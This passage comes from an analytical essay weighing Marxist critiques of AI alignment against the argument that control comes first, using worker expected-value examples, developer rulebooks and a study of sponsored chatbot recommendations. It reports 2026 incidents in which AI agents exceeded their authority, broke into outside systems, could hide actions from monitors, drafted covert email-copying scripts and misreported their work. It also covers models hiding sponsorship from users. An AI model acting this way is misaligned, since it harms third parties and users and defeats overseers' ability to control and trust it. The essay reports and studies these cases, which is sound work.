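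A rough calculation with the same firm shows what odds the hope requires. Suppose a successfully aligned system lets the owners impose split X, and wages fall from 60 to 50. A failed one gives the workers the 70 of split Y with probability *p*, and otherwise wrecks production and leaves them with nothing. Workers who care only about their expected wages should prefer failure if 70*p* is more than 50, which requires *p* to be above about 71%. If the owners no longer needed workers, and successful alignment would leave the workers with 5 instead of 50, *p* would only have to be above about 7%.

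The best defence of the article's conclusion is therefore that success would be so bad for workers that they have little to lose. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that a failed system kills people, which would raise the threshold. It also leaves out other ways for workers to improve their position. They might win a share of the firm or take it over, and then they would need the technology to work. A cooperative of packers would want scheduling software that pursues the goals its members voted for, and a socialist government would also want software that pursues the goals it sets.

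### The firm as a paperclip maximiser

The article's best-known comparison involves the *paperclip maximiser*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a very capable AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The system turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, because its goal gives no weight to anything else. The thought experiment is meant to show that a trivial goal can be dangerous if a powerful system pursues it without limit.

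The Sublation writer thinks this simply describes capitalism, a world already ruled by "profit maximisers". The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026) quotes a similar remark by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

Part of the Sublation argument is psychological, attributing the paperclip story to the "guilty conscience" of the people who spread it. This is hard to test, and it would not matter much if it were true, since people can project their own faults onto something that really has those faults. The comparison between firms and maximisers is more interesting. A mining company that pours waste into a river to save money need not want to harm anyone downstream. Its managers may even dislike what they are doing, but if they stop and profits fall, the shareholders can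 replace them. So an organisation can keep pursuing a goal that few of its members would choose for themselves, which is close to what people fear from AI.

A firm also differs from the paperclip maximiser in important ways, because it needs workers, customers and a functioning legal system, and its employees can go on strike or talk to a journalist. Wright compares settlers who needed indigenous labour with settlers who did not. A firm that depends on workers is like the first group and has a reason to keep them alive. The paperclip maximiser would have no such reason once it could build its own machines.

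If the comparison holds, it makes the fear of AI more credible. Societies have struggled to restrain profit-seeking firms even though people run these firms and can sue them, and a more capable maximiser that did not need people would presumably be harder to restrain. The Sublation article uses the comparison to dismiss the fear, then recommends a course that might produce such a system.

A Marxist could answer that the maximiser to worry about is the one that works as intended. The writer suspects that the owners don't object to a maximiser as long as it maximises profit. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, such a system would be directly aligned with its owners but socially misaligned, and no amount of research into making AI obey its operator would help. This answer is an argument for changing who the operator is, so I think it would be stronger without the recommendation to hope for failure.

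### Other Marxist accounts of AI

Other Marxists start from the same premise about class and reach different conclusions about what to do. The Sublation writer wants "a thousand AI generated flowers" to bloom, but McLean, in *Capitalist AI*, wants to stop capitalists from developing AI any further, because they use it to watch employees, wage war and fire people. He still admires the technology itself, and describes his awe when a program transcribed a half-hour interview in two minutes. He would keep machine learning for a communist society, and cites Marx's remark that workers needed time and experience to distinguish machinery from capital's use of it.

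Villarreal (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, rejects both the hopes and the fears that technology companies have about AI. He expects class struggle to decide the course of AI, "rather than the hidden inner logic of an alien intelligence". He points out that shorter working weeks came from struggle and not from new machines. On this view, workers have nothing to gain from a misbehaving AI system, because only their own organising can improve their conditions.

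Villarreal also has an unusual account of how ideology gets into a model, which he borrows from the French Marxist Louis Althusser. Althusser thought that institutions make people into who they are by addressing them in a certain role, as when a policeman shouts "hey you" and the person who turns round becomes a suspect. He called this *interpellation*. Villarreal thinks that companies do the same to chatbots through hidden instructions. Microsoft instructed its Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, to be positive and entertaining. After Sydney declared its love to a New York Times reporter, Microsoft also instructed it not to discuss itself or its opinions.

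Villarreal concludes that many language models are "subjects" with experiences, but he counts text inputs as experiences, which assumes most of what he wants to show. His observation about roles does not depend on this argument. A company can shape whose side a chatbot takes by telling the chatbot what it is, without giving it an explicit political goal.

Two books place the class relation deeper in the technology. Matteo Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (2023) traces AI back to the division of labour, and argues that its designers modelled it on the organisation of work more than on the brain. Villarreal similarly argues that freelance illustration already worked like a machine before image generators existed, because clients sent a short description and got back a picture. If Pasquinelli is right, taking over the machines and using them for something better will be harder than McLean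 hopes. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff take seriously the possibility that capital will eventually do without human workers. This brings them closer than the Sublation writer to the alignment researchers' fears, although the danger they describe comes from capital.

Of these writers, only Kronlund-Drouault (2024) ran experiments. In *Propaganda is All You Need*, he argues that large language models express the "dominant ideology" because the companies that train them protect their class interests. To see how training affects political ideas, he trained GPT-2, a small and already old model, on Trotskyist texts. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a smaller distance between two lists should mean that the words are closer in meaning. After training, the distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" rose from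 1523 to 5345, while the distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2199 to 385.

These changes are in the direction one would expect from training on Trotskyist texts, but Kronlund-Drouault himself calls the words "cherry-picked". He also reports no comparison with a model trained on non-political texts, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the texts' politics. Even a solid result would show only that whoever trains a model can change its political associations, not that commercial models favour owners. Kronlund-Drouault infers that they do mainly from who owns the companies.

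His theory is also hard to refute. He takes the apparent neutrality of most models as a sign of the dominant ideology. He thinks models from the French company Mistral are slightly to the left of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but says this doesn't mean they depart from that ideology. He concedes, however, that the theory fails to explain political conflicts over gender. A more useful version would specify in advance which answers a model serving the owners would and would not give.

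The most systematic attack on the idea of alignment is &&&'s *The Questions Concerning the Ethics of AI* (2026), an essay in an online theory magazine by the editor of a journal in the philosophy of technology. The essay proposes testing any ethical question about a technology by asking whether it takes the existing economic order for granted and whether it would disappear if society owned the means of production collectively. If so, the question belongs to "bourgeois morality", which presents the norms of a capitalist society as universal.

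The tests work best on fairness in hiring. A researcher who asks whether a screening program treats all applicants equally assumes that people compete for jobs and that somebody else owns the workplace. The essayist thinks this question would be mostly pointless under collective ownership. The essayist claims that alignment fails in the same way, because people who appeal to "human interests" assume a united humanity, when class has already divided it. The only legitimate alignment problem would then be whether a technology serves the interests of socialism.

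But making an AI system do what somebody wants would still be a problem under socialism. The boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points would have done the same if the public had owned it. Collective ownership also wouldn't settle the dispute between the two packers who feel differently about being watched at work. The essayist could reply that the essay is about whose values AI should serve, and that socialism would at least remove the conflict over who takes the profit. That claim is narrower and more plausible than the one in the essay.

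Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, is less dismissive of ethics. He wants to combine AI ethics with political economy and critical theory. This proposal assumes that AI ethics can improve in response to the criticism.

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, make a parallel argument with colonial history in place of class. They argue that AI companies that merge everyone's preferences into one objective ignore the unequal conditions in which people formed those preferences. They cite reports that contractors in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for reviewing disturbing material to make a chatbot safer, while firms in rich countries took most of the gains. Zhang and Lu also warn against treating "Global South users" as a uniform group, because a well-paid technology worker and a content moderator with an insecure job in the same country relate to AI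 very differently.

The objection that "humanity" can hide the conflict between owners and workers also applies to the Marxist term "the working class," which can hide the conflict between engineers and raters. A Marxist can answer that both groups would gain from owning the firm, but they would still have to agree on how to divide the proceeds.

### Counting the word "class"

If talk of humanity hides class, research on AI might leave class out too. In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren (2024) looked for class in the work of academics who criticise AI, where it should be easiest to find. In June 2023 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for papers that combined AI with terms such as "Marx", "capitalism", "feminism" and "racism". From 1,212 results, they kept the 300 that were critical studies of AI and available in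 full and in English.

They then used an algorithm to sort the papers into six clusters by vocabulary. Words about capital, labour and surveillance were concentrated in two clusters, which together contain 95 papers. The table gives the average number of times some terms appear per paper. The last column gives the average for these two clusters combined, weighted by the number of papers in each.

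| Term | In the 95 papers | In the other 205 | In all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| class | 1.22 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| capitalism, capitalist | 16.05 | 3.71 | 7.6 |
| gender | 5.6 | 12.69 | 10.4 |
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 | 10.7 |

"Class" appears less than once per paper on average, and "gender" appears about twelve times as often. Ericson and colleagues conclude that critical researchers have brought gender, and to some extent race, into the mainstream of their field, while class remains mostly in a subfield of its own. They also worry that the word "bias" makes deep injustices look like glitches that engineers could fix.

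The study's methods make this comparison less clear. The search terms included "feminism" and "queer" but not "class", so the search was bound to find papers about gender and could miss papers about class that didn't use the word "capitalism". Ericson and colleagues counted "class" only where it had a space on each side, which leaves out "classes" and "working-class", but they counted "gender" inside longer words such as "gendered". On the other hand, some of the occurrences of "class" probably have the machine learning meaning of a category that a program sorts things into. The contrast between the 95 papers and the rest also partly results from the method, as Ericson and colleagues acknowledge, because the algorithm formed the clusters from word frequencies.

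These problems probably don't overturn the finding that class is a minority interest in this literature, because the gap is so large. The finding also fits with Smart and colleagues' observation that alignment papers rarely specify whose values they mean. But a missing word is weak evidence of concealment. A researcher who studies why facial recognition fails on darker skin has no particular reason to mention class. And capitalism comes up more than seven times per paper, so these critics are not avoiding the economic system.

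Ericson and colleagues also criticize many of the Marxist papers for applying a ready-made theory to AI, which risks too little empirical grounding. Much the same is true of the Sublation article and the &&& essay, neither of which examines how any particular AI system affects any particular group of workers.

### Who says so, and whether it is true

Much of the Marxist case is about motives. The Sublation article says that both AI companies and safety experts have "massive incentives" to make current systems look close to general intelligence. The &&& essay adds that academics are also wage labourers who compete for posts and grants, and that young philosophers now think it smart to publish on AI ethics.

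These observations may explain why people write so much about AI risk, but they don't show that the risk is unreal. People who profit from a warning can still be right, and nobody should reject Engels's account of factory life because his father was part-owner of a cotton mill. An AI company may exaggerate the dangers of its product to make it look powerful, or play them down to avoid regulation. Since the profit motive can explain either claim, it is little help in deciding which one to believe. It is even harder to explain the views of Bengio and the philosophers who signed the pause letter this way, and the Sublation writer puts "academics" on the side of capital without saying what they would gain.

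The best Marxist answer is that the theory of ideology explains why some ideas get money and attention and others don't, and was never meant to test whether those ideas are true. The claim that AI might escape human control could be true and still benefit owners if the public discusses it instead of wages. It is also not a fallacy to consider the source of a claim when the evidence is unavailable. If an owner announces that a scheduling system has reduced injuries but will not release the records, the packers have good reason to discount his claim. Once he releases the records, they should judge the claim by the injuries recorded there rather than by his motives.

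### The class that speaks for everyone

Marx's own theory also appeals to a universal interest. In the *Manifesto*, Marx and Engels mocked the German "True" socialists for defending the interests of "Man in general", who belongs to no class and exists only in philosophical fantasy. But they also described the proletarian movement as that of "the immense majority, in the interest of the immense majority", and expected its victory to end class rule. In their terms, this looks like a rising class presenting its interest as the interest of all.

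Marx and Engels acknowledged in *The German Ideology* that every class struggling for power, including the proletariat, must at first represent its interest as the general interest. Earlier rising classes became new ruling classes, but they thought the proletariat could not free itself without abolishing classes. In their view, a workers' revolution would leave no propertyless class to rule over, and former owners would eventually have the same interests as everyone else.

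This would be a good answer if the prediction were reliable. In several twentieth-century states, a party took power in the name of the workers, and officials then ran the economy and enjoyed privileges that workers did not. Many Marxists reply that those states never put production under democratic control, and the &&& essayist does ask for democratic organisation as well as collective ownership. But the essayist simply asserts that the interest of all humanity is "necessarily socialist", and doesn't explain who would control the AI systems in the meantime. If a committee decided what the models should do on behalf of the workers, its members would have interests of their own, which they could describe as the interests of the working class.

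## The reply that control of AI comes before the question of whose interests

Many alignment researchers could accept that owners and workers have opposed interests and still think the class critique takes up the wrong question first. Somebody has to be able to make a very capable AI system pursue a chosen goal before anyone can decide whose goals it should pursue. If nobody can, the warehouse owner and the packers may both lose everything, leaving no profit to split.

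### A shared interest in survival

This reply rests on two claims. The first is that nobody, AI companies included, can yet reliably make a very powerful AI system do what they want. The second is that such a system, once out of control, would be a disaster for every class. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the second claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On their view, everyone would die, including AI companies' shareholders, even if a socialist government built the system.

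Christiano's narrow definition of alignment implies a similar order of work, since it leaves out broader problems partly because he thought them less urgent. Burns and colleagues are more explicit in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They plan to align the first model that can automate alignment research, then use it to help align more capable ones. One of their assumptions, headed "No need to solve human values", amounts to the postponement that Smart and colleagues criticised.

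Burns and colleagues don't claim that the assumption is true by default, and they want researchers to test it or prepare for it to be false. The assumption seems plausible for the worst outcomes, because a developer does not need a theory of fair wages to know that a system should not kill the packers. It is less plausible for harms that fall mainly on one class. Burns and colleagues hope, among other things, to use a superhuman model to judge whether an action risks people's lives or well-being "in important ways", but somebody has to decide whether "important" covers a scheduling system that wears out packers' backs over ten years.

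The plan also assumes that AI will progress gradually enough to leave a period between somewhat superhuman models and superintelligence. Burns and colleagues need that period to finish the technical work. Anyone who wants to postpone the argument about whose interests count also needs that period, because otherwise there may be no time for it.

The strength of the control-first reply depends heavily on how likely uncontrollable AI is. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) say that disagreement about this is arguably one of the root differences between two groups they call Ethics and Alignment, though they warn that both labels are stereotypes. The Alignment group generally expects that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. The Ethics group thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future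 is negligible, if it is possible at all. If the Ethics group is right, packers who accept the control-first reply would be putting off a real dispute because of a negligible risk.

Bristow and colleagues also report the accusation that people who worry about extinction belong to an elite whom AI is unlikely to harm unless it harms everyone else first. That may explain why some rich people are more interested in extinction than in discrimination or low pay. But anyone who makes this accusation accepts that extinction would harm owners and workers alike, which is a premise the control-first reply depends on.

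### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

The claim that companies cannot reliably control their own systems is easier to test now than in 2024. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI said the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

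Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between July and September in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during security tests. One model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after tightening security, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched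 all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also said on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority.

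In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. The same month, NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, one employee had told the bot four times not to act on its own. NewCore has a commercial reason to publicise such cases, but the developers' own disclosures are harder to dismiss because they embarrass the developers.

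There is also evidence of progress. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reported in its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, though on a test that the company wrote and ran itself. But within a month OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for going out of scope, so the good result did not carry over.

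OpenAI did release a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. It said the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope, as Help Net Security reported in *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). So companies have some control over their models and can often make them more obedient, but they cannot count on it.

By OpenAI's account, the agents in the Hugging Face case were trying to do well on the test they had been set. They broke the limits on how to do it, much as the boat-racing program collected points and ignored the race. OpenAI could still stop its systems, pause training and cancel a release. These incidents therefore support the claim that companies cannot reliably keep capable agents within their authority, but they do not show that a future system would kill everyone. That prediction relies on judgements about systems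 that don't exist yet. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Some Marxist critics deny that AI is getting out of control. They argue that a small minority of executives, investors and officials controls it and decides how fast it develops, and that talk of "humanity" losing control conceals this. The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for that view because nobody at OpenAI chose it. But the critics are right that OpenAI decided to run the test, pause training and start it again. An owner can fully control whether a system is built while having very little control over what it then does.

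This gives the critics a better argument, because if owners decide how much risk to take and other people suffer part of the harm, the conflict of interest helps cause the control problem. In November California's justice department accused OpenAI of having "knowingly tested highly cyber-capable AI models without proper oversight and safety measures". No court has yet ruled on this. If the accusation is true, the public had an interest in slower, more careful testing that the company did not share, and nobody could have put off that conflict until control was solved. A control-first researcher can accept this and support stricter regulation. Bristow and colleagues find that the Ethics and Alignment groups already back many of the same policies.

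### Whether values can wait

The control-first reply also assumes that developers can solve the technical problem now and choose the values later. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. He thinks this method probably fits some moral theories better than others. Under utilitarianism, people should produce the greatest total happiness, which is also a quantity to maximise. Rights are harder to accommodate because they rule out certain acts however much total good they would do.

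The warehouse shows why this could matter to workers. Suppose a scheduling system earns one point for each parcel and loses 1,000 points for each injury. If a faster pace would move 1,500 more parcels a month and injure one more packer, the system speeds up. If the penalty were 2,000 points, the system would keep the slower pace in this case, but it would still speed up if doing so moved 2,500 more parcels. A packer who claims a right not to be injured for the sake of output is asking for a limit that does not depend on the number of parcels. Gabriel notes that the most promising techniques for adding such limits require programmers to specify the limits completely in advance, and even then systems respect them only approximately.

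Some of the doubts Gabriel raised in 2020 now look weaker. He thought that several moral theories require an agent to understand what a reason is, which most systems of the time could not do. Today's language models can discuss the reasons for a rule in detail. But GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% suggests that being able to understand a limit is not enough to make a model respect it, while GPT-6 Astra's 0% suggests that developers can train models to respect at least some limits. Gabriel concludes only that the methods may influence which values developers can build in. He still thinks designing AI to be compatible with many different values is a good aim, but developers would have to work towards it deliberately.

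He also distinguishes two conceptions of alignment. The *minimalist* one tries to keep AI tied to some plausible set of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while the *maximalist* one aims at the best values for a whole society or the world. The control-first reply puts the minimalist task first. Gabriel agrees with the observation behind the minimalist view, that optimising for almost any single measure can turn out badly. But he points out that a system could be safe and reliable and still be far from what people want. For the packers, an obedient scheduling system that helps the owner cut their wages would be an example.

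### What people would do with obedient machines

If developers solved control first, in a way that left the choice of values open, whoever held the systems would make that choice and would have considerable power over everyone else in the meantime. Burns and colleagues want to get a judgement from their superhuman model about whether an AI system follows "a user's instruction faithfully". A system trained to follow instructions faithfully would serve anyone the company running it accepted as a user.

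Control-first researchers can answer that workers can at least take over or tax an AI system that works, but could not bargain their way out of a disaster caused by an uncontrolled one. Labour movements, for example, have won shorter hours and higher wages from factories they did not design. This is a good answer if workers keep enough power to press their claims later. Bristow and colleagues observe that both camps seem to worry about design choices that will be hard to reverse, so the control-first camp has its own reason not to leave the question of who holds the systems until last.

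Matthew Barnett, who has written about the economics of AI, argues that if people learn how to make AI pursue the goals they intend, they will mostly use it to increase their own consumption. He reasons that having an obedient AI is roughly like having more money, and people spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. He cites American data from 2019, in which the median household devoted only 3.1% of its spending to gifts and charity. He expects the market to reinforce this, because a customer would rather buy an AI system that works for her than one that works for all of humanity, just as employers prefer to hire people who will work for them.

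Barnett is arguing against people who expect aligned AI to bring about some moral ideal. He is particularly concerned about animals and AI systems that might be able to suffer, and class is not his main worry. He says that a world where everyone is rich and spends money on themselves is not obviously worse than one where they spend it on each other. But his argument has a harsher implication if only some people own the systems. If a warehouse owner has AI that can do all the packing and the packers have none, the packers' living standards will depend on how much of his consumption involves them.

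One objection is that people can only eat and drive so much, so once they are rich enough, they will spend a larger share of their money on their moral aims. Barnett replies that people today are far richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. For the packers, however, the amount matters as well as the share. If the owner's spending grew a hundredfold and he still gave away 3.1%, his gifts would be about three times his entire former budget. A few such owners might support a town of former packers, but the packers would have no claim to the money, and the owners could stop giving at any time. The 3.1% figure is also for a median household, and people who own AI companies may give a different share.

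### A worker's bet

Suppose a packer is asking whether she should want alignment research to succeed. She values a future without powerful AI at 5 and one with an uncontrolled AI at 0. She values a future with a powerful AI aligned with its owners at 3, since she survives but loses her bargaining power, and one with an AI aligned with everybody's interests at 10.

First suppose that alignment makes powerful AI much more likely, because companies don't want to build machines they cannot control. The chance that somebody builds powerful AI is 0.2 if alignment is unsolved and 0.9 if it is solved. If alignment is unsolved, her expected value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0, or 4.0. If alignment is solved but every aligned system serves its owners, her expected value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.2. She is worse off because alignment makes a future she dislikes much more likely.

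Now suppose companies are so determined to build powerful AI that the chance they do so is 0.9 whether or not alignment is solved. If alignment is unsolved, her expected value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.5. Solving alignment raises it to 3.2, even though all the systems still serve their owners.

| Chance that somebody builds powerful AI | Alignment unsolved | Alignment solved, all systems serve owners |
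|---|---|---|
| 0.2 if unsolved, 0.9 if solved | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 either way | 0.5 | 3.2 |

The results are sensitive to the assumptions. In the first case, if a share *q* of aligned systems served everyone, her expected value with alignment would be 3.2 + 6.3*q*. She would break even at a *q* of about 13% and want alignment solved above that. Even with every aligned system serving its owners, she would want alignment solved if the chance that companies build powerful AI without it were above 36% instead of the assumed 20%.

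How bad she thinks an uncontrolled AI would be also matters. In the first case, alignment makes her better off if she would lose more than 4.5 times as much from an uncontrolled AI as from an owner-aligned one, with both losses measured against having no powerful AI. With the values above, she would lose only 2.5 times as much. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI would kill her children may well put the ratio much higher, and would then favour alignment in both cases.

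An owner who assigned a value of 10 to AI aligned with owners, and otherwise agreed with the packer, would gain from alignment however likely companies were to build powerful AI. In the first case, his expected value would rise from 4.0 to 9.5 while the packer's fell to 3.2. So a shared interest in avoiding uncontrolled AI does not guarantee a shared interest in alignment research. But the example doesn't support the Sublation writer's hope that alignment will fail, because once somebody has built a powerful AI, the packer gets 3 if it obeys its owner and 0 if nobody controls it. At most, the first case justifies wanting companies to build less.

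The dispute therefore depends on whether alignment changes what gets built and on who controls the result. Events in 2026 give some evidence on the first question. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's standards, and advertised GPT-6 Astra as a model customers could delegate tasks to "with greater confidence". Better alignment evidently helps a company sell AI. But OpenAI also resumed training its most capable models soon after one of them had evaded its restrictions. These decisions concerned current products, and companies might be more cautious with a system that could kill them. Still, the decisions make 0.2 look rather low as the chance that such a system would be built without alignment.

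Laws could lower the chance of an uncontrolled AI. Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on marketing AI systems that fail tests of safety and control. If a law also stopped companies from building such systems, and lowered the chance of an uncontrolled AI from 0.9 to 0.2, it would raise the packer's expected value from 0.5 to 4.0 before anyone had solved alignment. But the same law would let companies build as soon as they could show that their systems obeyed them, and her expected value would then fall to 3.2 if all those systems served their owners. She would have good reason to support the law and to demand, before the systems pass the tests, a say in who controls them.

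## Who sets an AI system's goals, and whose side models take

A packer who wants a say in who controls AI first needs to know who controls it now. Suppose her warehouse has a chatbot that answers staff questions about shifts, pay and sick leave. Investors funded the company that developed the model, and they expect a return. The developer chose the training data and wrote rules for how the model should behave, and raters compared its answers. The warehouse owner, who is the business customer, then added a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that the packers normally never see. The packer types her question only after all of this has happened. A colleague may lose a shift because of the answer, although he has never used the chatbot and nobody asked him.

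Everyone in this chain except the colleague has some influence over the model. The packer can affect one conversation, the owner every conversation in his warehouse, and the developer every conversation anybody has with the model. Investors seldom pick individual answers. They influence the model mostly by pressing the developer for revenue, and how much influence they have depends on the terms of their ownership.

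### Serving one principal and failing another

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, sorts the things that can go wrong in such a chain. He starts from the economics of delegation, where a principal cannot be sure that her agent will do what she wants. He then describes three "axes" along which an AI system can be misaligned:

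- *Objectives*: the goal in the system's code is a poor stand-in for what the principal really wants.
- *Information*: the principal cannot observe, check or predict what the system does.
- *Principals*: the system serves some people's goals at the expense of others'.

His main example is predictive policing. A police force wants to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the developer trains the model on past arrests. Arrest records reflect where the police have been more than where people have committed crimes. Based on the model's predictions, the force sends more officers to districts that were already heavily policed, the officers make more arrests there, and those arrests go into the next round of training. The residents, who have to live with the extra stops, are also the least able to get the model corrected.

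The warehouse chatbot could fail on each axis. Suppose the developer counts a conversation as a success if the packer doesn't write again. Packers who give up in frustration then count as successes, which is a failure of objectives. Better measurement could fix this, but the packers would still lack information, because they couldn't tell whether the owner had instructed the chatbot to play down injury compensation. The owner knows what he instructed and can read the logs, so he has the information he needs. If he gave that instruction and the chatbot follows it, the chatbot is well aligned with him, but the packers lose their compensation.

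LaCroix says that reducing misalignment along one axis does not guarantee reducing it along the others. In this case it could even make things worse, since a chatbot with a better objective and closer monitoring is a more effective tool for the owner. He concludes that we should ask whether a system is "aligned enough", for whom, and with what downsides. He also concludes that institutions have to keep answering these questions, because engineers cannot settle them once and for all.

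He goes too far in claiming that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks as the number of people grows, until "human values" are either an empty set or too abstract to guide a machine. Some shared wishes are fairly concrete, such as the wish that a chatbot should not explain how to make mustard gas.

LaCroix's names for the groups also obscure class differences. He uses "shareholders" for everyone directly involved in creating, deploying or profiting from a system, including consumers and end users, and "stakeholders" for the people it affects. An investor who earns money from an advertisement and a user who overpays because of it are both shareholders. A rater would be one too, because she is directly involved in creating the system. He expects the most serious failures where shareholders and stakeholders are different people, but some of the best evidence of conflict concerns companies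 and their own users.

### What the developers' rules promise

Developers now publish some of the rules they train their models to follow. The best known are the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 and the Model Spec, which OpenAI first published in 2024 and has revised several times.

Anthropic wants Claude to trust three kinds of principal, in roughly this order: Anthropic itself, business customers (which it calls operators) and users. Claude should treat a business customer much as a new employee treats a reasonable manager, and follow an odd instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. But Anthropic says the order is not a strict hierarchy, because users keep some protections that a business customer cannot remove. Business customers may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not use it against them. Claude should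 always tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and should never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks. It should not manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions.

Under these rules, the warehouse owner could limit the chatbot to questions about shifts. A packer who asked about compensation would at least learn that she had to ask someone else, perhaps her union. But the owner could not have the chatbot use her fear of losing her job to talk her out of a claim.

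Anthropic also addresses how Claude should treat people in a conversation who are not its principals. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing the other side's interests. So if the owner used Claude in wage talks, Claude would have to be honest with the packers but would still try to keep their wages down.

OpenAI ranks instructions to its models in what it calls a chain of command. Its own highest rules come first, then instructions from business customers, whom it calls developers, then those from users. When instructions conflict, the higher one generally takes precedence. In the versions of late 2025, OpenAI also forbids its models to adopt revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. A business customer can still tell the model to sell something, because that instruction comes through the chain of command.

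Both companies address concentrated power. OpenAI says that humanity should remain in control of how people use AI and shape its behaviour, and it rules out uses that erode participation in civic processes. Anthropic argues that people who seized power illegitimately used to need the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI could make that cooperation unnecessary, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as those people could, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone gained it, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and how openly that person acts.

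A Marxist would notice that Anthropic's rules protect a packer fairly well from deception but hardly protect her bargaining position. Anthropic gives building better products as an example of a fair way to gain power. An owner who becomes much more powerful by replacing his packers with machines has done nothing that Claude is supposed to refuse to help with. Anthropic also forbids Claude to help with illegal discrimination against users on the basis of protected characteristics, but in American and British law these generally do not include income or class.

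Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, objects that the company can rewrite such a document on its own. A national constitution restrains a government largely because the government needs other people's consent to change it. If Anthropic decided that business customers should be free to exploit users' emotions, neither users nor workers could veto the change. The best reply is that publishing the rules still has some effect, because critics can compare them with the model's behaviour and would notice if a protection disappeared. Companies have also experimented with public input to their rules, but input that a company can ignore does not answer Hall's objection. Even a rule that nobody could repeal would help users only if the models followed it.

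### Recommending the expensive flight

Advertising is a good test of whose side a model takes because the company and the user often want different answers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Wu, Liu and colleagues studied what could happen if a company asked the model itself to favour the company's sponsors (*Ads in AI Chatbots?*, 2026).

Wu and colleagues set up 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, they told each model that some airlines were sponsors and encouraged it, but did not require it, to prefer them. In the first experiment, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one that cost about half as much. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so that a model's opinion of a particular airline would not matter, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model,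 type of user and level of reasoning. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored flight. None gave false information about prices, durations or stopovers, but when they mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average.

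| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after raising a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

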